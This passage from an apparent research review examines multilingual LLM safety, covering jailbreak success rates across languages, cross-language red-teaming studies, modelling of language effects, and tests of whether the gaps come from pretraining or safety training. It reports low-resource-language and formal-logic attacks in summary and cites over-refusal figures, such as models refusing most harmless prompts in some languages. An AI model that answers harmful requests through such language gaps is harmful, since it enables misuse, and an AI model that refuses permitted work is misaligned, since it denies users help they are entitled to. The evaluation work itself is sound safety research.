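The attacks also changed which languages looked safest. Averaged over the six models, English was the safest language for plain requests but the least safe when an attack rewrote the request in formal logic. Telugu was among the least safe for plain requests but the safest under both attacks. Atil and colleagues suggest that models follow unusual instructions better in languages they know well, so an elaborate attack works less well in Telugu. If so, a model's language skills can make it look unsafe in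 one test and safe in another, even when its safety training is the same.

### English against Spanish

Models can also rank differently in two languages when both are high-resource. *Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) compared US English with Mexican Spanish on four models that accept images as well as text. Red-teamers wrote 363 harmful scenarios in English, each in a text-only version and a version with an image, and native speakers translated them into Spanish. Nine people in each language rated the answers for harm from 1 to 5, and any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack. The percentages below are therefore shares of ratings.

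| Model | English, all prompts | Spanish, all prompts | English, text only | Spanish, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3 | 11.4 | 11.6 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1 | 11.2 | 17.7 | 10.5 |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5 | 32.0 | 55.4 | 33.3 |
| Qwen Omni | 31.2 | 35.6 | 30.5 | 36.4 |

Pixtral Large, from the French company Mistral, was the most vulnerable model in English, and Alibaba's Qwen Omni was the most vulnerable in Spanish. Different people rated the two languages, so differences in their strictness could explain some of the change in any one model. If one group were stricter overall, all the models' scores would shift in the same direction, but Qwen Omni was rated more vulnerable in Spanish than in English, while Pixtral and GPT-5 were rated less vulnerable.

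Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training that developers carried out mostly in English, which they think tuned the models to the rhetoric of English attacks. Their data fit this explanation poorly, because a model that had learned to recognise role-play attacks in English should resist them best in English, but role-play worked less well in Spanish than in English. The researchers could access the models only through the developers' interfaces, and they acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the differences come from training data, safety training or filters.

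### English reversal in 61 configurations

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They sent the 315 MultiJail prompts in ten languages to 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI (which makes Grok) and DeepSeek. They ran each model at up to four levels of randomness in word choice, which made 61 configurations. They sent every prompt to each configuration ten times, which produced about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 judged the answers. Two human evaluators checked 300 of its verdicts on whether the answer was safe, and one agreed with 93% of them and the other with 97%.

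English had the highest rate of unsafe answers in 22 of the 61 configurations: all 16 for Grok, all 4 for DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 for Claude. It did not have the highest rate in any GPT or Gemini configuration.

The count of 61 overstates the independent evidence, because changing the randomness setting barely changes a model's pattern. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with one configuration per model, English was weakest for 6 of 16. This matches the four Grok models, the DeepSeek model and one of the two Claude models. Two developers' models were therefore all weakest in English, and one of those developers, DeepSeek, had only one model. DeepSeek's unsafe rate was also only about 3% across languages, or roughly nine prompts in each, so its reversal must depend on a few prompts, however many times the team sent them.

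The reversal is much larger in Grok. Across its 16 configurations, 22.0% of English answers were unsafe, compared with 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali. The versions of Grok that reason before answering were safer overall, but they still gave unsafe answers more often in English (10.0%) than in Bengali (6.8%). In the versions that answer directly, the rates were 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali.

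Grok might have seemed safer in Bengali only because it did not understand the prompts. To check, Zhang and colleagues had a smaller GPT model flag answers in which Grok could not read the language or replied off topic. It flagged about 4% of the Javanese answers and fewer in the other languages. Excluding these answers and the requests that xAI's interface blocked changed the rates of unsafe answers to 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali.

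This check would miss a model that identified the subject of a request but misinterpreted its details. But the team also read 300 prompt-answer pairs from configurations that were weakest in English, and they report detailed harmful answers in English and short refusals in the low-resource languages.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for the reversal in 3,080 prompts sampled from XSafety, another multilingual test set. It covers ten languages, four of which are also in MultiJail, but its prompts were translated with Google Translate, unlike MultiJail's. English was weakest in 22 of the 53 configurations that completed the test, the same number as on MultiJail. The match is partly a coincidence, since eight Grok configurations no longer showed the reversal and eight GPT configurations now did. The reversal therefore appears on both test sets, but it is less closely tied to particular developers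 than the MultiJail results suggest.

Marx and Dunaiski's small single-turn test supports the same conclusion, since English was the safest language for all seven models, including Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3. The reversal may therefore be limited to particular versions of Grok and DeepSeek, or to particular prompts.

### Separating shared and model-specific effects

A raw unsafe rate mixes the safety of the model, the difficulty of the prompts and the effect of the language. Zhang and colleagues separate them with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates pupils' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions together. Here the model takes the place of the pupil, the prompt takes the place of the question, and a safe answer counts as a correct one. The probability of a safe answer is

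P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The terms are:

- θ (theta), the model's general safety
- β (beta), how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
- γ (gamma), what the language costs every model
- δ (delta), what the language adds to or takes away from one model's safety
- τ (tau), the extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, for every model
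- α (alpha), how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

In English, γ, δ and τ are zero by definition, so the formula measures other languages against English. The choice of baseline makes little difference to the main result. When the team used each of the other nine languages in turn as the baseline, English was still weakest in 19 to 22 of the 61 configurations.

An invented example shows how γ and δ combine. Suppose α = 1 and θ − β = 2 for two models, so each gives a safe answer in English with probability σ(2), or 88%. In another language, γ = 0.5 and τ = 0.

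| Invented model | Calculation | Safe in the other language |
|---|---|---|
| A, with δ = −0.8 | σ(2 − 0.8 − 0.5) = σ(0.7) | 67% |
| B, with δ = +0.8 | σ(2 + 0.8 − 0.5) = σ(2.3) | 91% |

The language makes a safe answer harder for both models, but model B's advantage in that language is larger than the shared difficulty. Since α is positive, a model is safer on a prompt in another language than in English exactly when δ > γ + τ. English is a model's weakest language only if this holds on balance for every other language tested.

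The formula also shows why gaps in percentage points can mislead. Suppose model A were safer in general, with θ − β = 4. With the same γ and δ, it would be safe 98% of the time in English and 94% in the other language. The gap would shrink from 21 points to about 4, even though the language's effect in the formula is unchanged. A developer can therefore narrow a gap in the raw rates by making a model safer in every language, without working specifically on the weak one.

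### Differences between developers

The fitted δ was mostly negative for Claude and GPT models, which means they were less safe in languages other than English than the safety loss shared across models would predict. It was mostly positive for Grok and DeepSeek. These values are averages over each developer's models, so Claude's average can be negative even though English was the weakest language in two of its configurations.

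The δ values seem to be stable features of the models. Changing a model's randomness setting shifted δ by about 0.05 on average, while δ differed by about 0.38 between two models with similar overall unsafe rates. The shared term γ was at most about 0.7 in size for any language, so differences between models are large enough to outweigh it.

The division between γ and δ is partly a matter of convention. Adding 0.3 to a language's γ and 0.3 to every model's δ in that language leaves all the predicted probabilities unchanged, so the method needs further assumptions to separate the two. In Zhang and colleagues' results, δ averaged −0.26 outside English, which suggests that it includes some of the loss of safety that models share. The difference between two models' δ in the same language is unaffected, because the added amount cancels out. The finding that Grok and GPT differ is therefore more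 reliable than any claim about how much Swahili weakens models' safety in general.

The shared language penalty, γ, also depends on which models are in the sample. Of the 61 configurations, 24 are Gemini and 16 are Grok, so γ mostly describes the penalty for those two families.

### Translation quality and particular prompts

If bad translations caused the gaps, prompts with worse translations should have higher τ. Zhang and colleagues scored the translations with four automatic measures and found that the scores correlated only weakly with τ (about −0.10), accounting for about 1% of its variation. Native speakers' ratings of the Chinese, Thai and Bengali prompts were even more weakly related to τ.

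A few prompts were exceptions. Native speakers rated 40 of the 945 translations they read as poor or unintelligible. Six of these 40 were among the prompts with the most extreme τ, compared with about two expected by chance. The Bengali translation of one prompt turned a request about stealing a car into a question about warming one up. Models often answered it, and the judge marked 57% of the answers unsafe. A few such errors can matter because most models give unsafe answers to only a few percent of prompts.

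Meaning can also shift when the translation is good. Native speakers reviewed 30 well-translated prompts with extreme τ values and found a cultural mismatch in 12, such as a reference to American social security numbers. Because the review covered only these prompts, Zhang and colleagues treat culture as a possible contributor to extreme values.

### How well language predicts a harmful answer

Zhang and colleagues also tested how well different kinds of information predict whether an answer will be safe. They measured this with AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a randomly chosen safe answer a higher score than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. They hid a random fifth of the results in one test and every result from one developer in another.

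| Information used | AUC, random results hidden | AUC, one developer hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Language alone | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Model alone | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Model and language | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Prompt and language | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Formula without τ | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Full formula | 0.94 | 0.83 |

Predictions from language alone scored 0.531, barely better than guessing. One reason is that the developers' patterns partly cancel out, since English is safer than other languages for GPT models but riskier for Grok. But even when the model was known, adding the language raised the score only from 0.70 to 0.71, and the choice of prompt matters far more.

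The prompt-and-language predictor looks up how often other models answered the same prompt safely in the same language. It scored 0.863 on developers it had never seen, so models from different developers tend to fail on the same combinations of prompt and language. However, this could be just because some prompts are hard to answer safely in every language. Zhang and colleagues did not check this by testing a predictor that used the prompt alone.

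Another of their tests suggests that this is most of the explanation. When they hid all the results in one language, the formula had no values of γ, δ or τ for that language and relied on the model's general safety and the prompt's difficulty in other languages, but it still scored 0.875. Including τ did improve the predictions for every developer whose results they hid, by 0.027 on average, so some prompts are harder in particular languages whoever built the model. Mistranslations would have the same effect, though, since every model reads the same faulty prompt.

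### Weaknesses that models share

The best evidence for shared weak languages comes from small open models. *Minionese* compares Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Cohere's multilingual Aya Expanse 8B in 18 languages. Llama failed to refuse about 8% of plainly translated harmful prompts on average in the five high-resource languages, but 97% in Zulu, 98% in Scots Gaelic and 100% in Yoruba. Qwen failed to refuse 75% in Yoruba, 90% in Scots Gaelic and 96% in Swahili. Aya had lower rates in most low-resource languages but reached 95% in Swahili.

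All three models also began to refuse less consistently at about the same resource level. The benchmark sorts its languages into four tiers by resource level and presents the prompts in four forms, including plain translation and a mixture of two languages. In the top two tiers, each model mostly refused in at least 75% of the combinations of language and form. In the third tier (Turkish, Indonesian, Hindi and Swahili), that share fell to 31% for Llama and Aya and 50% for Qwen. The models differed more in their rates than in which languages were weak. In the lowest tier, the average rate for plain translation was nearly 80% for Llama, about 55% for Qwen and about 35% for Aya.

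These rates overstate the danger, because *Minionese* counts every answer that is not a refusal. In Swahili, 96% of the Qwen model's answers were not refusals. Atil and colleagues tested the same model in Swahili, also with AdvBench requests, and their judge marked 36% of the answers unsafe. The two studies may have used different translations, but many of the answers in *Minionese* were probably useless or harmless.

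Some of the agreement between the three models could also come from the test. All three received the same Google translations, and the same judge assessed their answers after machine translation into English. If Google Translate garbles Yoruba, it will distort every model's results in that language. But the shared pattern is unlikely to be only an artefact, because Atil and colleagues, using a different judge, found that Qwen and Llama models were weakest in low-resource languages. They also found more unsafe answers in languages where models had lower general accuracy, with a rank correlation of −0.70.

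The commercial models in Zhang and colleagues' study share this weakness in a milder form. After adjusting for each language's general difficulty, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili, compared with 17% to 27% in the other seven languages. In low-resource languages, the models were also more likely to give a safe answer on one attempt and an unsafe one on the next.

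### Why δ does not identify the cause

γ includes anything that developers have in common, such as a shared neglect of Swahili in their safety training, and δ includes anything that differs between them, such as their pretraining text. γ therefore can't be read as the effect of pretraining, or δ as the effect of each developer's safety work. For example, a positive δ for Grok in Bengali could mean that xAI's corpus contained more or better Bengali text than its competitors' did, or equally that xAI's later training affected refusals less in Bengali than in English.

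The reversal rules out the simplest pretraining explanation, that more web text always makes a language safer. A more careful version is that extra English text also makes a model better at giving harmful help. This fits Vicuna, whose answers in low-resource languages were mostly unusable. It fits Grok less well. When Grok did not help in those languages, it mostly refused, so something made it more willing to answer harmful requests in English than in Bengali.

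Zhang and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism, but they suggest that developers may be aiming for different balances between helpfulness and safety. For example, if xAI trained Grok to refuse less often and did so mostly in English, Grok's refusals would have fallen most in English. Testing this would require versions of Grok from before and after that training, which only xAI could provide.

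## Testing the pretraining explanation

The pretraining explanation holds that refusal carries over poorly to a language the model has barely learned. The model converts each request into activations, long lists of numbers that encode the request's meaning, and safety training teaches it to refuse when the activations mark a request as harmful. With little pretraining text in a language, the activations would encode less of the meaning, so they may not mark a harmful request as harmful.

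In its strongest form, the pretraining explanation would mean that models cannot detect harm at all in some languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) found evidence against this in three open models. The researchers derived a harmfulness score from the models' activations in ten high-resource languages. The score still separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, often even where the models rarely refused, but harmful prompts scored lower in those languages. If scarce pretraining text is responsible, it weakens the signal that leads to a refusal without removing it.

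### The experiments behind the claim

The claim that the problem starts in pretraining comes largely from Shen and colleagues. They began with the 7-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2, which had only been pretrained. For safety training they used HH-RLHF, a set of English conversations in which people had marked the better of two answers. They machine-translated it to get equal amounts of data in five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French) and five low-resource ones (Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Mongolian and Urdu).

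They first fine-tuned the model on examples of good answers in all ten languages. They then trained a reward model on the translated preferences and used it for reinforcement learning on the fine-tuned model. For comparison, they tested Meta's own chat version of Llama 2. The table gives averages for each group of languages. As before, the harmful rate leaves out irrelevant answers, and the following rate is the share of answers that were relevant.

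| Version of Llama 2 | Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | Following rate, high-resource (%) | Following rate, low-resource (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77.4 | 80.4 | 33.0 | 24.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 57.4 | 70.6 | 37.8 | 28.2 |
| Fine-tuned, then reinforcement learning | 66.0 | 78.0 | 33.8 | 23.6 |
| Meta's chat version | 35.6 | 57.0 | 90.8 | 36.8 |

The base model was about equally harmful in high-resource and low-resource languages. Fine-tuning lowered the rate of harmful responses by 20.0 points in high-resource languages but only 9.8 in low-resource ones. Reinforcement learning then undid less than half of the improvement in high-resource languages but about three-quarters in low-resource ones.

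The reward model helps explain why. Given two answers, it picked the better one 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages but 49.4% of the time in low-resource languages, no better than guessing. A reward model that cannot distinguish a refusal from harmful help gives the chatbot random feedback. A technique for strengthening reward models raised the low-resource figure only to 49.9%.

Shen and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on one language at a time. Training in English cut the rate of harmful responses in English from 86% to 43%, but did not lower the average rate in the low-resource languages. Training in Kamba did not lower the rate even in Kamba, where it went from 74% to 75%.

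From these results, the paper argues by elimination that the gap comes from pretraining. The gap was small before safety training and grew during it, but the safety data was balanced across languages, so the paper rules out that data as the cause. In places it is more cautious, saying that the gap "possibly" originates in pretraining.

### Other reasons the training could have failed

The argument assumes that the safety data was equally good in every language, but having the same amount in each language doesn't guarantee that. Shen and colleagues used a small translation model, NLLB-1.3B, to translate the training examples, the test prompts and Llama 2's answers. If NLLB produced garbled Kamba, fine-tuning on it would have failed however much Kamba was in Llama 2's pretraining data. Bad translation could also explain the reward model's result, because it can erase the difference between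 a good answer and a bad one.

The paper acknowledges that translation may have added noise to its measurements, and that its budget did not allow a high-quality human evaluation. Repeating the training with Kamba examples written or corrected by native speakers could help separate the causes. If the model still learned nothing from them, bad translation would not be the reason.

The training may also have been too weak to show what safety training can achieve. In the low-resource languages, Meta's version had a harmful rate 23.4 points below the base model's, more than twice the improvement from the balanced data. The rate fell 40 points in Hausa, from 89% to 49%, compared with 33 points in Chinese and 36 in French. Meta hasn't disclosed its safety data, but it probably included little Hausa, so what Llama 2 had learned of the language in pretraining was enough for a large improvement. More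 recently, Neuwinger and colleagues sharply reduced harmful answers across dozens of languages with safety training alone, though on newer base models.

Meta's results can also support the opposite conclusion. *LSR* (2026), a safety benchmark for West African languages, cites reductions of about 45% in high-resource languages and 20% in low-resource ones as a sign that safety training is biased towards high-resource languages. These figures match Shen and colleagues' description of Meta's model. The 45% is slightly too high, since a fall from 77.4% to 35.6% is 41.8 points. Both readings remain possible because the data Meta used is unknown.

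The measurements are also unreliable. The base model gave relevant answers to only a quarter to a third of prompts, so its harmful rates are based on a small and possibly unusual set of answers. Counting harmful answers as a share of all answers, including irrelevant ones, reverses the gap between high- and low-resource languages. For Meta's chat version, the share was about 32% in the high-resource languages and 21% in the low-resource ones, where most answers were irrelevant. The balanced fine-tuning left the low-resource share unchanged, at about 20%.

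The judge was probably too strict as well. Its instructions defined an answer as harmful if the model "engages with the request on-topic", which could include a harmless answer. The judge rated 30% of the English answers from Meta's chat version as harmful, whereas Nguyen and colleagues' strictest judge found no harm in Llama 2's first answers to requests from the same test set.

### Adding multilingual text

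Shen and colleagues tested the explanation more directly by comparing Llama 2 with ALMA, which had further pretraining on multilingual text. They gave both models the balanced fine-tuning.

| | Llama 2, fine-tuned | ALMA, fine-tuned | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate, high-resource (%) | 57.4 | 55.0 | −2.4 |
| Harmful rate, low-resource (%) | 70.6 | 68.2 | −2.4 |
| Following rate, high-resource (%) | 37.8 | 40.0 | +2.2 |
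| Following rate, low-resource (%) | 28.2 | 29.8 | +1.6 |

They concluded that pretraining on more text in low-resource languages can partly relieve the problem. But the harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap between them stayed at 13.2 points. Training the model for longer could also have produced an equal improvement in both groups, and a change of 2.4 points may be noise.

The result does not refute the pretraining explanation either. Shen and colleagues say that ALMA's extra text included low-resource languages, but they don't say whether it included the five they tested. If it contained no Hausa or Kamba, the pretraining explanation gives no reason to expect the gap in those languages to shrink.

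### Correlations with web text

Other researchers have tested whether models are less safe in languages with less web text. Kanepajs and colleagues compared the 24 official languages of the European Union, whose shares of Common Crawl ranged from 43.8% for English to 0.0044% for Maltese. They took 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless but suspicious-looking ones from OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, and used Google Translate to put them into the other languages. GPT-4o mini then classified each answer as accepting the request, rejecting it or unclear. For each model, they fitted the equation

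P(accepts a harmful prompt) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β₀ + β₁ ln s)))

where s is the language's share of Common Crawl in per cent. A negative β₁ means that the model accepts more harmful prompts in languages with less web text. The last two columns below put the shares for English and Maltese into the fitted equations.

| Model | β₁ | Statistically significant | Predicted rate in English (%) | Predicted rate in Maltese (%) |
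|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | Yes | 4 | 18 |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | Yes | 4 | 13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | No | 1 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | No | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | No | 6 | 3 |

The results for Claude and Gemini are weak evidence against the relationship because each model accepted only about 1% of the harmful prompts (roughly 30 of 2,400), too few to show a trend. Gemini kept its rate this low partly by refusing nearly 90% of the harmless prompts too. Llama is a better counterexample, since it accepted more harmful prompts than either model and showed no sign of being worse in languages with little web text.

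The estimates depend heavily on how the models behaved in English, Irish and Maltese, which together account for about two-thirds of the variation in the logarithm of web share. Kanepajs and colleagues also checked which languages the developers said they supported. OpenAI and Google listed every official EU language for their chatbots except Irish and Maltese. These are also the two languages with the least web text, so a correlation cannot separate the effect of scarce text from the effect of the developers' weaker commitment to those languages.

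Translation errors add to the problem. A native speaker read the 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had accepted in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. The English version of one was a question about how a business could take advantage of marginalised groups. The Latvian version was about how a business could make use of those groups' advantages, and GPT-4o recommended hiring a diverse workforce. If such errors are more common in languages with less text, they will make models look less safe in those languages, whatever safety work the developer did.

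Aziz and colleagues found a steeper decline in their three smaller models, Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in low-resource languages, so they were not refusing at random. But in the same six low-resource languages, Gemma refused 70.3% of harmful prompts and Qwen only 28.8%. A language's share of the web cannot explain that difference, though differences in the models' pretraining data might.

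### Correlations with a model's accuracy

A model's accuracy in a language measures how well it knows that language more directly than web share does. Atil and colleagues compared unsafe answers on HarmBench with accuracy on MMMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, in the eight of their languages that MMMLU covers. They found a rank correlation of −0.70, but this pools all six of their models. A model may be less safe in its weaker languages, but less capable models may also be less safe regardless of language, and the pooled correlation mixes these two patterns.

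The correlations for individual models, calculated from the paper's figures, mostly support the first pattern. For five of the models, including GPT-4o, the correlation is between about −0.7 and −0.98. For Claude Sonnet 4 it is about +0.3, because Claude gave as many unsafe answers in English, its most accurate language, as in Swahili, its least accurate. With only eight languages, a rank correlation has to be stronger than about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and the correlation for Qwen2.5 7B is slightly weaker than that.

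However, accuracy alone does not determine safety. Llama 3.1 70B scored 63% on MMMLU in Bengali and gave unsafe answers to 38.0% of the harmful prompts. Qwen2.5 14B scored almost the same in Arabic (65%) but gave unsafe answers to only 7.5%. Accuracy also depends on what developers do after pretraining, including instruction tuning in each language. That work may improve both accuracy and safety in a language, which would produce the same correlation.

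### Open models and their pretraining data

The best measure would be how much text in each language a model was trained on. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) note in *Apertus* that companies releasing a model's weights often disclose little about its training data beyond the total amount. The Apertus team, however, published the scripts for preparing its data, which comprised 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40% in languages other than English. They describe versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen as focusing on small sets of high-resource languages, though they credit Qwen3 with wider coverage.

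If broad pretraining were enough to make safety carry over to other languages, Apertus should have an unusually small gap between English and those languages. The table shows the percentage of harmful WildGuardMix prompts that drew a harmful answer. It averages Neuwinger and colleagues' results for individual languages separately for nine high-resource languages, six medium-resource ones and three low-resource ones (Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba). The English prompts come from the same templates as the translated ones, so the English rates differ a little from those for the original English prompts.

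| Model | English | Other high-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | 4.3 | 14.2 | 12.6 | 12.1 |
| Apertus 8B | 6.3 | 11.2 | 10.1 | 11.5 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 4.1 | 8.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.6 | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 11.9 | 6.3 | 8.8 | 8.1 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

Apertus has one of the largest gaps, despite its broad pretraining. The differences between languages also don't fit the pretraining explanation. Both Apertus models are much safer in English than in other languages, but outside English they are about as safe in low-resource languages as in high-resource ones. The 70B model gave harmful answers to 15.8% of the German prompts and 10.4% of the Yoruba ones. The low-resource figures are less certain, because Neuwinger and colleagues left out unusable answers, and the 70B model got stuck repeating itself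 on most Amharic prompts.

A shortage of German text is unlikely to explain the difference between English and German. The model refused 41.4% of harmless prompts in English but only 2.0% in German, so it was much more likely to refuse prompts of any kind in English. This suggests that its training after pretraining taught it to refuse mainly in English.

Llama shows the reverse. It refused 1.3% of harmless prompts in English, but 46.8% in Hungarian and 50.2% in Dutch. It also gave very few harmful answers in those two languages (0.6% and 1.2%). Some of its apparent safety outside English is therefore a general tendency to refuse, which has no obvious connection with the amount of Dutch or Hungarian on the web.

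The same results allow a rough comparison of Korean and Arabic, which get extra attention from developers, with Czech and Indonesian, which have more web text. This comparison doesn't clearly favour either explanation. On average, Olmo, Gemma and Llama gave harmful answers more often in Korean and Arabic than in Czech and Indonesian, as the pretraining explanation predicts. Apertus 70B gave them less often in Korean and Arabic, and Apertus 8B about equally often in both pairs. The differences were about two percentage points or less except in Llama (10.5% against 2.9%), which also refused far more harmless prompts in Czech and Indonesian.

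The best support for the pretraining explanation among these models comes from a later version of Apertus. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes how the developers continued pretraining the earlier models on a revised collection of text, along with images and audio, and then gave them new training as assistants. The table compares the two 8B versions on the same WildGuardMix prompts.

| Language | Apertus 8B (%) | Apertus 1.5 8B (%) |
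|---|---|---|
| English | 6.3 | 2.0 |
| German | 10.8 | 2.2 |
| Hindi | 5.5 | 0.6 |
| Thai | 12.3 | 3.4 |
| Swahili | 15.9 | 8.7 |
| Amharic | 7.8 | 6.7 |
| Yoruba | 10.8 | 9.6 |

The new version is much safer in languages with plenty of web text but only slightly safer in Amharic and Yoruba. German and Yoruba had the same rate in the old version but are more than seven points apart in the new one. Shen and colleagues saw a similar pattern in Llama 2, where safety training helped least in the languages with the least text.

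The cause is still unclear because the developers changed both stages of training. The new safety data may have contained little Amharic or Yoruba, or the model may have known those languages too poorly to learn from it. Apertus 1.5 also refuses more in general, and across languages it refused 29.6% of the harmless prompts, compared with 12.2% for the earlier model. It refused none of them in Amharic, so the general increase in refusals barely extended to that language.

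### Experiments that change the pretraining data

Zhou and colleagues call for controlled comparisons of both stages of training. A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that changed the pretraining data, either by varying the mix of languages or by filtering out harmful text, and then measured refusals in each language. The ALMA comparison seems to be the closest to such an experiment.

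Researchers have developed ways to filter harmful text before pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes using language models to rate text on five levels of risk, then rewriting harmful passages to explain the dangers. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (2025) covers only English and leaves other languages to future work. The Apertus developers filtered toxic text in nine languages, but measuring the filter's effect on refusals would require a matching model trained without it.

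Filtering dangerous English text out of the pretraining data could help explain the English reversal. If a model can use what it learns from that text mainly in English, filtering should make it safer mainly in English. If it can use the knowledge in any language, filtering should make it safer in every language it handles well.

Researchers could test whether scarce text causes a gap by taking two copies of one base model and continuing to pretrain one on Hausa and the other on the same amount of Igbo. Both copies would then get identical safety training, using examples in both languages that native speakers had checked. The pretraining explanation predicts that the Hausa copy will become safer in Hausa and the Igbo copy in Igbo. Any general benefit from longer training would appear in both copies, so researchers could not mistake it for the effect of a particular language, as they could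 in the ALMA comparison. The Apertus developers have released their base models and intermediate checkpoints, so an outside team could run this experiment without pretraining a model from scratch.

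## Testing the safety-training explanation

Researchers can test the safety-training explanation by training copies of one model on safety data in different sets of languages, then measuring how often each copy gives harmful answers in every language. If the explanation is right, a copy trained only on English refusals should be easier to jailbreak in Slovenian, and adding Slovenian refusals should remove that weakness. If a lack of Slovenian pretraining data is the main cause, the weakness should remain whichever languages the safety data covers.

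Most of these experiments use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on preferences between answers without a separate reward model. Each training example has a request, a preferred answer (here a refusal) and a rejected answer (here harmful help). Training reduces the quantity

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(refusal) / π₀(refusal)) − log(π(harmful) / π₀(harmful))])

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to an answer, π₀ is the probability that the starting model gave it, σ is the same function as in Zhang and colleagues' formula, and β is a constant, set to 0.1 in the two main experiments below. Before training, π and π₀ are equal, so the bracket is zero and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. The loss falls as the model makes the refusal more likely, relative to the harmful answer, than it was at the start.

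### Retraining Llama without its refusals

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, by Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, is the closest match to this design. They started from versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 chat models, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, from which other people had removed the refusals. The removal method takes the average difference between the model's activations for harmful and harmless instructions, treats it as a "refusal direction", and deletes that direction from the model.

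The team then retrained both models on RefusEU, a dataset it built in twelve European languages. Language models wrote the harmful questions directly in each language rather than translating them from English. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the refusals, and a version of the same model that does not refuse wrote the harmful answers. Each language has 2,889 training examples and 1,400 test questions.

The table shows harmful answers as a percentage of test questions. The higher-resource group is English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The lower-resource group is Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, all of which have far more text online than Hausa or Zulu.

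| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8B, higher-resource | 8B, lower-resource | 70B, higher-resource | 70B, lower-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's chat version | 2.02 | 18.49 | 1.61 | 4.42 |
| Refusals removed | 59.77 | 58.99 | 67.17 | 68.69 |
| Retrained on all twelve languages equally | 1.06 | 5.98 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on the higher-resource six | 2.56 | 3.85 | 0.59 | 5.18 |
| Retrained on English only | 1.76 | 3.29 | 1.17 | 9.06 |
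| Retrained on everything except English | 1.36 | 2.89 | 1.17 | 2.86 |

At 70B, the results fit the safety-training explanation well. The rate in the lower-resource languages was 9.06% after English-only training and 0.77% after balanced training. The difference was largest in Slovenian (19.80% against 1.47%) and Slovak (13.54% against 0.71%). Similarly, the rate in English was 2.36% when training left out English, compared with 0.05% after English-only training.

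At 8B, the order reverses. English-only training gave an average rate of 2.52% across the twelve languages, and balanced training gave 3.52%, the highest of the four mixtures. Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is insufficient and write that balanced data gave the lowest rates at both sizes, but their table contradicts the claim about the lowest rates. On RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic text, the small English-only model gave 0.99% harmful answers, against 2.23% for the balanced one.

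### Refusing in a different language

A likely reason for the reversal is that the 8B model often stopped replying in the user's language. After English-only training, it answered only 23% of Slovak questions in Slovak and 41% of Czech questions in Czech. The 70B model almost always replied in the language of the question. If the 8B model switched to English, it could refuse harmful requests in English even if its refusal training had not carried over to Slovak.

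Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained the 8B model eleven more times, each time on 2,889 examples in one language, so their results can help test this explanation. The table gives average results for questions in Polish, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, calculated from the paper's figures, and each model's rate in English.

| Only training language | Slavic questions answered in the same language (%) | Harmful answers to Slavic questions (%) | Harmful answers to English questions (%) |
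|---|---|---|---|
| German | 8 | 3.7 | 3.9 |
| French | 12 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Spanish | 37 | 7.2 | 6.6 |
| English | 46 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Lithuanian | 7 | 16.0 | 26.6 |
| Latvian | 20 | 24.7 | 35.0 |
| Portuguese | 76 | 13.5 | 5.3 |
| Italian | 84 | 13.1 | 3.7 |

Among the models that usually switched language, those that were safe in English were about as safe on Slavic questions, and those that were unsafe in English were unsafe on Slavic questions too. The Italian and Portuguese models mostly kept replying in the Slavic language, and they gave unsafe answers there at more than double their English rates. The paper doesn't name the language the models switched to, so English is a guess, but it would explain why the small model needed only English data and the large one needed more.

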